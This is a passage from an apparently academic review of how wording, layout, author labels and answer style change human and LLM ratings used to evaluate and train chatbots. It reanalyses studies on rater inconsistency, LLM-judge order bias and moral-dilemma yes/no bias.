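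In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had some people read pairs of chatbot answers and others hear the same answers spoken by a synthetic voice. About nine readers and nine listeners rated each answer on a slider from 1 to 100. Readers and listeners preferred the same answer for 53 of the 100 prompts, about as many as expected by chance.

Different groups of readers would not have agreed perfectly either. If the gap between two answers' ratings were as reliable as the average rating of a single answer, two groups of nine readers would pick the same winner about three-quarters of the time. The gap is probably less reliable, so the effect of listening is hard to judge from the 53% alone. Some of the disagreement between readers and listeners may also be reasonable, since a long list that is easy to scan on a screen can be tedious to hear.

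### Checking an AI's suggestions

Annotators increasingly review labels that an AI system has proposed. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested how the design of this task affects errors. They showed 2,784 people ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that, "according to the AI", was the company's emissions for a given year and category. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves and made some of them wrong. Every item had a correct answer, unlike items in hate speech labelling.

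Beck and colleagues randomly varied three things. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. Half the participants could earn a bonus for being among the most accurate 10%.

Only the required correction made a difference. People who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer suggestions, as expected if they were saving effort. They accepted more wrong figures, a result emphasised in the paper's summary, but also rejected fewer correct ones. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared when the analysis accounted for who the participants were and how long they spent.

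Attitudes to AI mattered more than any of these changes. About 1,200 of the participants had completed a survey of those attitudes a week or more earlier. Those favourable to AI missed more errors, while sceptics wrongly rejected more correct figures but were more accurate overall. The mix of suggestions favoured the sceptics, because four of the seven that counted towards accuracy were wrong. If the AI had been right 95% of the time, the sceptics' false alarms might have outweighed the errors they caught.

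The share of errors people caught also depended on the kind of error. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what to count. Taking more care would not necessarily have helped people who did not understand the rules.

### Labels that name an author

An authorship label can change people's beliefs about a text. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave each participant one of two stories of about 200 words, both written by Claude. One group read that the author was "J. Taylor", an American writer, a second group read that it was Claude, and a third saw no author's name.

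Participants' combined ratings of the story's creativity, originality, enjoyment and their willingness to recommend it averaged 4.72 out of 7 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of the differences was significant, but with 254 people in the analysis, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. The difference between the human and AI labels was about *d* = 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.17 to 0.45.

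That interval includes the result of a much larger project, *The authenticity penalty*, by Justin Berg, Manav Raj and Rob Seamans. In 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 people, they found that telling people an AI was involved lowered ratings by 6.2% on average (*d* = 0.24). Todasco and Cesare would have needed about 270 people in each group, instead of about 80, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Michigan Ross, Berg's business school, notes that it is an open question whether the penalty will last as AI writing becomes more familiar.

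The label had a much clearer effect on how much work people thought the story had taken. Their typical estimate was 148 minutes for the human author and 6 minutes for the AI. People who guessed longer times also enjoyed the story more, even among those who knew the author was an AI. Perceived effort may make a story more enjoyable, but people who enjoy a story may also assume it took longer to write.

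AI labels have had mixed effects on how accurate people think content is. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a random sample of British adults trusted an article less when it carried an AI label. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about public policy. Almost everyone who saw a label believed it, but the label made no significant difference to how accurate they thought the message was.

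Whether a rater should ignore the label depends on what she is judging. The author's identity is irrelevant to how well a story is written, because the words are the same whoever wrote them, but it is evidence of whether an article is accurate when she cannot check the facts. A developer who wants ratings based only on the text can hide the author from raters.

### The style of the answer

The experiments so far kept the items the same and changed something around them. People also respond to an answer's style, which is part of the item being judged. If changing the question shifts ratings, the developer can choose the question that matches what she wants to measure. But if raters reward a confident tone or greater length, a model trained on their choices may learn to sound confident or write more, whichever question she used.

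De Lima, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Stability Regimes for Framing-Sensitive Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested whether the style of a factual claim affects people's willingness to accept it. They rewrote plain claims to sound more emotional, for example, or to begin "It is widely acknowledged that". In 2,400 judgements, people's willingness to accept false claims varied with the style, but their willingness to accept true ones did not vary reliably. The evidence for the first result is modest (*p* = 0.038), and the rewritten claims were not always equivalent. One plain claim says that the guitarist Stevie Ray Vaughan was born in Dallas, Texas, but its emotional version mentions only Texas. Readers who trust the source could also reasonably treat a claim of wide agreement as evidence.

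Findings conflict on whether people prefer longer answers. Broukhim and colleagues found that people rated longer answers higher, especially when they read the answers. Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between the answers people preferred and those they rejected. This may be because of how the answers were chosen, since Broukhim and colleagues made sure that a quarter of their pairs differed greatly in length, while Bansal and colleagues capped every answer at 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. Longer answers may also contain more useful information, so a preference for them isn't always a bias.

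Context can change how much style influences raters. The raters in Malaviya and colleagues' study mentioned style less often when they knew more about the user, which suggests that style influenced them less when the question was fuller. But the reasons people give may not reflect what influenced them. A better test would give raters long and short versions of the same answer, with and without context about the user, and measure whether the context reduces the advantage of the longer one.

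## Inconsistent ratings in existing preference datasets

Nobody has run a large experiment on how wording affects ratings of chatbots, but researchers can search existing ratings for signs that raters contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues did this in 2026 to support their claim that many of the ratings used in RLHF may not express a preference at all. They argue that developers should check whether raters have preferences before debating how to combine them.

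Testing this required datasets in which one person had rated the same item, or a very similar one, more than once. Few such datasets exist, because developers rarely pay anyone to rate an output twice.

### PRISM and PluriHarms

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to chatbots about topics of their choice. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. Up to four models answered the opening message, and their replies appeared side by side. The highest-scoring model then continued the conversation, giving two replies to each later message. The two replies usually differed, because the models choose their words partly at random, but they could be identical.

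In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 Americans to rate, from 0 to 100, how harmful it would be for an AI to answer each of 150 prompts. Everyone rated every prompt once, in random order. A language model had written the prompts by turning each of 5,692 starting prompts into 11 versions, from completely benign to clearly harmful. An algorithm then picked the final 150, favouring borderline cases and allowing at most two versions of the same starting prompt.

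### Scores 15 points apart

Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model to measure how similar two prompts were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. They kept pairs that the same person had rated and whose similarity was at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the person's two ratings differed by 15 points or more. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) met this criterion, as did 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms.

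The PRISM figure includes many pairs that are not contradictions. The person rated the same reply twice in only 65 of the 136 pairs. The other 71 pairs consisted of different replies, nearly always to the same message, and a rater can give different replies different scores without being inconsistent.

An appendix reports a very different result for the same cut-off of 0.9: PRISM had 43,933 pairs, of which 54.9% were inconsistent. The paper does not explain the difference. Most of the larger pool may be rival replies that people rated side by side. The pool covers about 1,400 people, or roughly 30 pairs each, and people who chose their own topics are unlikely to have repeated themselves so often. Rival replies could supply that many pairs, because four replies to one message make six pairs, and Kirk and colleagues asked each person for six conversations, which gives up to 36 pairs. The paper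 also reports that the typical PRISM rater gave conflicting scores to 56% of their similar pairs, which fits the larger pool much better than the smaller one.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

Ghafouri and colleagues looked more closely at the 44 inconsistent pairs in which the message, the reply and the model were all the same. One person had said "Hello" and received the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Her scores for this reply were 10, 50 and 100. The researchers sorted the 44 cases into four categories, drawing on the theories of Converse, Slovic and others:

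| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Non-attitude**: the rater has no real preference | 25 (57%) | The reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| **Constructed preference**: the rater forms one on the spot, and several standards could apply | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| **Measurement artefact**: the rater is careless or confused about the task | 4 (9%) | A reply that just repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
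| **Genuine preference**: the rater has a real but unsettled view | 1 (2%) | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

To classify a case, Ghafouri and colleagues considered the type of content, the quality of the reply, the pattern of scores, whether different standards would favour different scores, and whether anyone could plausibly have a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes, and they see this as evidence that the categories capture real distinctions. However, generic content was one of their reasons for calling something a non-attitude, so this result follows largely from their criteria.

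The paper acknowledges that other researchers might classify some cases differently, and that the 44 cases cannot show how common each category is among ratings in general. It also does not report how often people gave *similar* scores to identical replies, so the 44 cases cannot be used to judge how reliable PRISM's raters are.

Some of these repeats may not be separate judgements. Ghafouri and colleagues describe them as ratings from different occasions, but several of the replies are too specific to have come up in two conversations. One, for example, refers to investing tips the user has just received. The model probably produced the same text twice on one screen, and a rater who noticed this might have scored one copy and ignored the other. In four of the nine PRISM examples the paper describes, one of the scores is exactly 50, the middle of the slider. If the slider started there, some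 raters may not have moved it.

The "Hello" ratings must have come from at least two screens, since no screen showed three replies from one model. PRISM participants rated replies next to other replies, and their scores decided which model they would talk to next. Someone could sensibly rate a plain greeting at the top of the scale when the alternatives are worse and near the bottom when they are better. She would prefer some greetings to others without having a fixed idea of where a greeting belongs between "Terrible" and "Perfect".

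### Seven pairs of prompts

The 673 PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the two prompts equivalent in three pairs and one prompt more harmful in the other four. In one of those four, the first prompt asks how a school records and shares grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps about its pupils. About half of the raters scored the second prompt more than 15 points higher, as the researchers thought they should.

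Across the four unequal pairs, raters did this 106 times. An appendix classes these answers as consistent, yet the headline figure of 240 inconsistent pairs includes them. Without them, at most 134 pairs remain, or 20% of the total. (The main text defines "consistent" differently for these pairs, but by its definition 255 of them would differ by 16 to 30 points, which is more than the 240 pairs that differ by 15 or more.)

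The equivalent pairs are a better test of wording:

| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm scores | Scores more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Where Goldman Sachs executives studied** | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| **Finding security flaws in an app** | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| **Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems** | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |
| **All three pairs** | – | 16.7% |

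One person gave the two reactor prompts scores of 100 and 0. Random answers would not explain why the second prompt's average was 15 points lower, so something in the text must have influenced people. It may have been the wording, or some raters may have thought the second prompt had a less destructive aim. The first is a request to increase reactivity rapidly while "ignoring alarms", and the second is a request to "maximize reactor power output".

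The app prompts are not clearly equivalent either. One asks how a researcher would find weaknesses "without exploiting them", and the other has no such reassurance. In a pair about self-injury, Ghafouri and colleagues treat a similar reassurance as a reason to rate a prompt as less harmful. Nobody rated the same PluriHarms prompt twice, so the 16.7% also includes any variation that would have occurred without a change in wording.

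Ghafouri and colleagues surveyed 15 people. Some of the materials varied the rating question, asking how much people "like" an answer or how much they "prefer" it. Research on chatbot ratings lacks this comparison, but the paper reports wording effects only for two pairs of harm prompts. The average scores within a pair differed by a mean of 17.7 points, and the difference was significant for one pair. About 13% of participants, or two people, changed their score by 15 points or more. These numbers are hard to reconcile, because the reported average and spread imply that the larger difference was about 26 points, and 15 people could hardly produce that if only two of them changed their scores by 15 points or more.

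### Are consistent raters stricter?

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the more consistent PluriHarms raters gave higher harm scores. Inconsistent raters may therefore make a safety dataset's judgements more lenient as well as noisier.

The researchers measured consistency here without repeated or equivalent prompts. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each rater and theme, the researchers divided the variance of her scores within the theme by the variance expected in random sets of her scores. They counted a rater as more consistent if her ratio was low. Raters with ratios below the median gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the rest, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and her average score was −0.65. Demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, so developers could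 not use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

A high ratio isn't necessarily a fault, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. The language model's prompts about guns, for instance, ranged from a request for the legal steps for buying one to a request for a smuggling guide. A rater who scores these very differently has a high variance because she recognises the difference in harm.

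The scale's upper limit could also explain part of the correlation. Suppose a rater gives the five prompts in one theme 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and gives five milder prompts 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. A stricter rater scores every prompt 30 points higher, up to the limit of 100, so she gives the first theme one score of 90 and four of 100. The variance within that theme is 250 for the first rater and 20 for the second. Dividing by the variance of all ten of each rater's scores gives ratios of 0.27 and 0.04. The stricter rater looks about seven times as consistent only because her scores can't go above 100.

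Dividing by each rater's own overall variance therefore does not remove the problem, and it can create the opposite one. If the five milder prompts formed a theme, the stricter rater's ratio for it would be higher than the first rater's (0.48 against 0.27). The net effect depends on how many themes have scores near the top of the scale. The paper and its appendices report no check for this, although a reanalysis could leave out themes with average scores near either end.

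### Removing inconsistent raters

According to the paper's summary, removing inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and recorded whether most of them had given it more than 50 points. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of raters instead of from everyone, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half.

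Seventeen prompts is 11.3%, not 18.6%. The published figure apparently adds the two comparisons together, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%.

Dropping any half of the raters would change some verdicts. If the share of raters scoring a prompt above 50 were spread evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts, dropping a random half would change about 6 of the 150 verdicts. The true number could be higher, because PluriHarms favours borderline prompts. The remaining changes are roughly what one would expect from keeping the stricter half. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering raters this way produces a better reward model.

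### Objections and replies

One objection is that the raters were not paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies remain among people who passed attention checks and depend on the content and wording of the prompt. Li and colleagues had excluded the eight people who failed such checks. But three checks among 150 prompts would not catch someone whose attention lapsed now and then during a task that typically took over an hour.

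Another objection is that inconsistencies average out in a large dataset, which is partly true of random errors. Suppose 75% of raters prefer output A to output B, and a random tenth of choices are reversed. A's share falls to 70%, and the gap between the reward model's scores for the two outputs shrinks from about 1.1 to 0.85. A still scores higher, as it would if any fraction below half of the choices were reversed.

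Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect of inconsistent ratings by reversing some of the choices in a public preference dataset before training reward models on it. Reversing 10% at random lowered a small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected replies halved when 16% of choices were reversed for the small model and 33% for a larger one. Reversing the 30% of choices closest to a tie did far more damage than reversing the clearest 30%. This matters because raters are presumably least consistent about close calls. But the test is harsh, because someone who can't decide between two replies would pick the worse one only about half the time.

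Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the errors are not random, because inconsistent raters are more lenient. That claim depends on the doubtful measure of consistency. They also argue that a better statistical model of noise would not be enough, because developers should discard non-attitudes but improve the question when preferences are constructed. This is sensible advice if developers can tell the two apart, but the researchers concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference may produce identical ratings.

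They also concede that someone who picks A over B 75% of the time has a weak preference that may be worth training on, and that nobody knows how common the problems are or how much they affect finished models. They respond to the objection that checking would cost too much by saying that developers could start by showing raters 5% of the items twice, which in their example adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

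### Asking raters again

A few small recent studies have asked people to repeat their earlier judgements. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies, then compared the same pairs three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They were less likely to prefer the same reply again if they had first called it "slightly better" rather than "much better", so the researchers used only the "much better" choices to test their models.

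This difference counts against the idea that most of these raters had no preference. If they had answered at random, the strength of their first answer would not have predicted whether they repeated it.

Scores may be less stable than the rankings they imply. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people scored how much the sections of 50 research papers contributed on two occasions, and their rankings were more reproducible than their scores. If the same is true of chatbot ratings, a 15-point criterion will count some ratings as inconsistent even when the rater would always choose the same reply.

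Judgements with a clearer standard may also be easier to repeat. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports 24 cases in which people rated the similarity of two AI replies again, after a delay and with the replies in reverse order. The two ratings were identical in 16 cases for overall similarity and in 19 for similarity of meaning.

Wu's evidence seems to suggest the opposite. He asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI replies and then explain their choice. Four times per person, the next page showed the reply they had rejected and described it as their choice. They missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and many praised the reply they had rejected. Wu concludes that raters construct their preferences while answering. But the page showed only one reply, and people can forget which of two unfamiliar texts they chose even if they had a good reason for choosing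 it. Showing them both replies again, without saying which they had picked, would have tested whether their preferences were stable.

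## Language models as raters

Developers increasingly use language models as raters because people are slow and expensive. In the tweet-labelling study by Reiter and colleagues, GPT-5.4 labelled 3,000 tweets three times for about $12, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did the same for 73 cents. Yagubyan notes in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) that LLM judges now rank models' outputs, supply scores for public leaderboards and replace human raters in RLHF. Unlike many older automatic measures, they also don't need a human-written answer to compare a text with.

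Some of the shifts in the human labelling experiment may have happened because people got bored or tried to save clicks, which a model doesn't do. But a model still works from a question, instructions and a layout, and its ratings may depend on features of these that people ignore.

### Repeating a design and changing it

Reiter and colleagues used the kappa statistic, (*p* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), where *p* is the share of tweets on which two sets of labels agree and *c* is the share expected by chance. Suppose a model calls a third of the tweets hate speech under each of two designs. The labels would then agree by chance on about 56% of tweets (1/9 + 4/9). At that rate, the median kappa of 0.76 between designs would mean agreement on about 89% of tweets, and the median of 0.91 for a repeated design about 96%.

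In this example, rerunning the task would change about 4% of the labels, and running it with another design would change about 11%. The true gap between these figures is probably a little larger, because the comparison between designs used each model's most common label over three runs, which removes some random variation.

The table shows each model's average kappa, and how two changes to the design affected the percentage of tweets it labelled offensive.

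| Model | Kappa, same design | Kappa, different designs | Asking for both labels together (points) | Six tweets per prompt (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4** | 0.93 | 0.84 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 0.94 | 0.79 | +6.8 | −4.5 |
| **Llama 4** | 0.97 | 0.77 | +2.0 | −5.9 |
| **Mistral Medium 3.5** | 0.87 | 0.77 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 0.79 | 0.74 | −0.1 | −5.3 |
| **Mistral Large 3** | 0.92 | 0.68 | +3.2 | −5.5 |
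| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 0.46 | 0.35 | +6.4 | −20.0 |

More repeatable models were sometimes more sensitive to the design. Mistral Large 3 reproduced its own labels much better than Llama 3.1 70B did, but its labels depended more on the design. A model's labels can also be unstable even when the average effects are small. Batching changed the share of tweets that GPT-5.4 labelled offensive by only 0.1 percentage points, but raised the share it labelled hate speech by 3.6 points.

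### People and models on the same tweets

Reiter and colleagues compared the models with Kern and colleagues' annotators, leaving out the six designs that asked for confidence scores because no human version had asked for them. For offensive language, the models' standard deviation between designs was 4.6 percentage points, 1.4 times the annotators' 3.3. For hate speech, it was 5.1 points, 1.9 times the annotators' 2.7.

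These ratios compare different sets of designs. Half of the models' designs put six tweets in one prompt, and none of the human versions did anything similar. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, also strongly affects the result for offensive language, because batching lowered its rate by 20 points. A rough calculation from the published effects for each model suggests that, without it, the models' standard deviation would be about 3 points for offensive language, slightly below the human figure, and about 4 points for hate speech, still well above the human figure.

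How the question was asked certainly affected the better models. They were probably more sensitive to it than people were when judging hate speech, but not clearly more sensitive when judging offensive language.

### What confidence scores miss

In the other six designs, the models also had to rate their confidence in each label from 0% to 100%. If confidence was lower whenever a label depended on the design, a researcher could identify those labels without testing other designs.

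Mistral Large 3's confidence scores were too high to indicate how often its labels would change. Its average confidence in its hate speech labels was 84%, yet its label changed between designs for 38% of the tweets. Even accurate scores would not show how much the percentage of tweets labelled offensive might change. A model might be 60% confident about each of 300 borderline tweets, call them all offensive under one design and call none of them offensive under another. Low confidence would mark those tweets as doubtful, but it would not show that their labels would all change in the same direction.

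The scores also depend on how the task is presented. Asking the models for their confidence raised the share of tweets they labelled offensive by 2.3 points, and presenting tweets in batches lowered their average confidence in those labels by 6.6 points.

Reiter and colleagues go slightly beyond their data when they conclude that a model's confidence does not measure how stable its labels are across designs. In 93% of comparisons, GPT-5.4 was less confident about a tweet whose offensive-language label changed between designs than about one whose label stayed the same. The lowest figure for any model and label was 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. Confidence can therefore help a researcher choose which tweets to check by hand, but it does not help them estimate how much another design would change the total.

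### Rewording the prompt

Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, varied the wording of the prompt, which Reiter and colleagues did not. GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer each calls for, such as a number or a place, using 20 prompts meant to be equivalent. GPT-4o mini was right 81% of the time when told to examine the question's meaning and identify the expected type of answer, but only 55% of the time when asked what kind of answer someone asking the question would expect. Llama's accuracy ranged from 39% to 76%.

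Wording seemed to matter much less when the models rated political claims on a six-level scale of truthfulness. Liu suggests that factual knowledge keeps the answers stable. However, the scoring gave partial credit when ratings were close. When ratings had to be identical to count, two prompts agreed on only 46% to 71% of claims.

In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) compared factual questions with questions about beliefs and values, using models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They measured the share of prompt variants that produced a model's most common answer, which averaged 0.85 for factual questions and 0.79 for belief questions. Replacing words with synonyms made almost no difference for either kind. Paraphrasing the instruction gave 0.94 for factual questions and 0.89 for belief questions.

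Changing the order of the answer options gave far lower figures, 0.49 for factual questions and 0.33 for belief questions. The factual figure is surprisingly low, because a model that usually answers correctly should pick the right option wherever it appears. Some of the shuffled answers may therefore have been compared by letter instead of content. Without the order changes, the averages are 0.91 and 0.86, so belief questions are still less stable. These models were answering questions, not rating work, but a model judging which reply is "better" also has no fixed answer to rely on.

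Both studies set the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. This makes a judge's verdicts more repeatable but can increase the effect of wording. Suppose that at a higher temperature a judge picks answer A 60% of the time under one wording and 40% under another. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely verdict, so it always picks A under the first wording and B under the second.

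Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, found this pattern in Qwen3.6-27B and, more weakly, in Gemma 4 31B. Each model judged 40 pairs of answers under 48 wordings, with the answers in both orders and each judgement repeated several times. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 nearly eliminated random variation in Qwen's verdicts, but the paper's measure of dependence on wording rose almost fivefold. If every verdict had been A or B, the chance of picking a given answer would have had a standard deviation across wordings of about 7 percentage points at temperature 1 and 16 at temperature 0. Agreement between single verdicts under different wordings also rose, from 57% to 71%, so checking only that agreement would have missed the increased dependence on wording.

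Randomness can also make wording look more important than it is. Yagubyan found that replacing a prompt with an equivalent one changed the majority verdict in a quarter of cases, but the test covered only ten questions and used two small OpenAI models as judges. Even when the prompt stayed the same, about 14% of single verdicts differed from the majority, so some of the changes could be due to chance.

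Questions can also influence answers by suggesting one. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models about legal, medical and financial cases. For example, "Is this a courts question?" and "Is this a consumer question?" are about the same description of a legal problem but name different categories. The benchmark bears on LLM judges only by analogy, because the models were not judging other models' outputs. A judge asked "Is this hate speech?" is answering a question of the same form, and could give a different label if it had to choose from a neutral list.

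Kim and colleagues emphasise that models can have high average accuracy but almost never answer every version of a question correctly. This is a very strict test, because a model that answered each version correctly 95% of the time, with errors unrelated to the wording, would answer every one of 54 versions correctly only about 6% of the time.

### Swapping two answers

In pairwise comparisons, the clearest test of sensitivity to irrelevant context is to show the same two outputs in the opposite order, because the order cannot affect which output is better. Several studies from the second half of 2026 used this test.

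Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, had four judges compare summaries of 200 newspaper articles. The summaries in each pair were about the same length, and the judge had to choose one. The layout that put the article first produced these results:

| Judge | Chose the first summary in both orders | Chose the second summary in both orders |
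|---|---|---|
| **DeepSeek-V3.1** | 52% | 1% |
| **GPT-OSS-120b** | 19% | 6% |
| **GPT-5-mini** | 15% | 12% |
| **GPT-4o-mini** | 11% | 17% |

When the article came after the summaries, all four judges favoured the second summary, though GPT-OSS-120b only slightly. Zarei and colleagues note that in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A judge that prefers the first answer in one layout may therefore not prefer it when the prompt is rearranged.

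Allowing ties did not reliably make verdicts more consistent. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never called two summaries equal, but when the article came first, offering that option raised the share of pairs on which its choice depended on the order of the summaries from 53% to 70%. All four judges became more consistent when they were allowed ties and also had to assess each summary in writing before comparing them. Much of that consistency came from ties, as the judges called the summaries equal in both orders in more than half of the comparisons. Ties may be the right answer for such similar summaries, but nobody checked the verdicts against human ones.

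Stronger models are less sensitive to the order in which options are presented. In *Tampered ML* (2026), Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues asked models to compare 1,858 pairs of experiment designs. Each pair contained a design from a published paper and a copy with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original 66% of the time, but chose it in both orders for only 43% of pairs. These figures imply that swapping the order changed its choice for about 46% of pairs. For Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, the share was roughly one in six.

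The benchmark leaves out pairs that some models found easy, so order probably matters less in ordinary use. In 92% of the cases where Opus 4.6 was right in only one order, another model judged that Opus's explanation had identified the planted flaw. Opus could evidently spot the flaw and was not just guessing, yet it chose the flawed design when the two were swapped.

Judges also differ greatly in how much order affects them. According to *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured whichever summary came second, GPT-4o-mini did so moderately, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed almost no preference. Order matters less when one output is clearly better. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), swapping the order of outputs from a stronger and a weaker Gemini model never changed which model won overall, although individual verdicts varied between identical runs.

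A verdict that stays the same after the swap can still be wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that the stable verdicts of four judges matched the reference answer on only 60% to 69% of pairs.

### Moral dilemmas for people and models

For *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and language models the same moral dilemmas. An earlier version, *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, describes a first study with 285 Americans and 22 dilemmas. The models preferred inaction more strongly than people did. In a second study with 490 people, every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", even when rephrasing the question made "no" stand for a different choice. People showed no such tendency.

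The preference for inaction is not necessarily a mistake. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a friend could put down a badly injured deer. In one version, he is waiting for your instruction, and you decide whether to give it. In the other, he is about to do it, and you decide whether to stop him. Someone who answers "no" both times lets the deer live in the first version and die in the second. Philosophers who think causing harm is worse than allowing it could defend that pattern, but it is much harder to defend if it comes from a preference for the word "no".

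Across 218 scenarios of this kind, the share in which a model answered "no" to both versions ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. Lee and colleagues chose scenarios on which ethical theories conflict, and the share averaged about 30% on these, compared with 17% on a random selection. Gemini was also inconsistent in the other direction, answering "yes" to both versions in 23% of scenarios.

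A bias towards "no" could come from the word itself, its place in the list of options or a reluctance to endorse what the question proposes. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these causes in ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models by asking whether they approved or opposed, reversing the order of the options and replacing "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. With extended reasoning turned off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly favoured the word "no" (0.70 on a scale from −1 to 1) and more weakly favoured the last option (0.21), but showed no clear reluctance to endorse.

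With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased when it answered yes or no. But with neutral labels, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (0.42), so it leaned towards approving when asked about approval and towards opposing when asked about opposition. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the neutral labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" also altered models' answers.

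When Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words, two other models classified the answers and agreed on 99.3% of them. Swapping the order or the labels in the classifiers' instructions never reversed a clear decision. The decisions also correlated strongly with the models' numerical ratings of each option, with a typical correlation of 0.87. This suggests that the models had fairly stable leanings on these dilemmas and much of the inconsistency came from making them answer with a fixed word or letter.

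### Whether tests on people can predict a model's response

Researchers often try out a questionnaire on a few people before using it. If models reacted to wording as people do, testing on people would also show how to phrase a task for an LLM judge.

The tweet experiments suggest that the same change in question format can affect people and models differently. When people were asked about offensive language and hate speech together, the share of tweets they labelled offensive fell by 6.0 percentage points. When models were asked for both labels together, with offensive language first, the share rose by 2.7 percentage points on average. One possible reason is that people could save effort by ticking a single box, while the models had to write a label for each question. Cheung and colleagues' results also suggest that people and models respond differently, because a pretest on people would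 not have revealed the models' tendency to answer "no".

This evidence is limited because only the tweet study compares people and models across several designs for labelling the same items, and it covers one subject and no Claude or Gemini models. People and models may well react alike to some changes, and a human pretest can still show that a definition is unclear, but it cannot replace a test on the model that will do the rating. Testing a different model is not a safe substitute either. Asking for both labels together raised GPT-4o-mini's rate of offensive-language labels by 6.8 points and GPT-5.4's by 0.2, although both models come from the same company.

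## What sensitivity does to the validity of an evaluation

A change in wording that moves ratings by three points can make them useless for one purpose without affecting another. A developer may use ratings to estimate how often a chatbot gives harmful answers, to find out which of two chatbots is better, to check whether this year's version improves on last year's, or to train a model.

### Levels, comparisons, trends and training targets

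An absolute level, such as the share of tweets that contain hate speech, includes the full effect of the layout. If a layout makes raters label an extra 5 in every 100 tweets as hate speech, the reported share is 5 percentage points higher. Reiter and colleagues calculated how much such effects add to the uncertainty about the share of offensive language in their 3,000 tweets. Sampling error alone, the only part that labelling more tweets would reduce, gave a 95% margin of 1.5 percentage points either way. Including variation between repeated runs and between task designs raised the margin to 11.1 points, and including the choice of model raised it to 12.8.

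Comparisons between systems are safer than absolute scores, because a shift that affects both systems equally doesn't change the difference between them. Suppose raters call 20% of one chatbot's answers harmful and 14% of another's, and a stricter wording adds 5 points to both. The scores become 25% and 19%, but the gap is still 6 points. Statisticians make the same distinction in generalizability theory, which estimates how well a score would hold up under other, equally acceptable conditions. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the theory to language models as raters. Relative error covers whatever changes the order of the things being rated, and absolute error also covers shifts they all share. Using the same wording for both chatbots removes the shared shift from the comparison but leaves the relative error unchanged.

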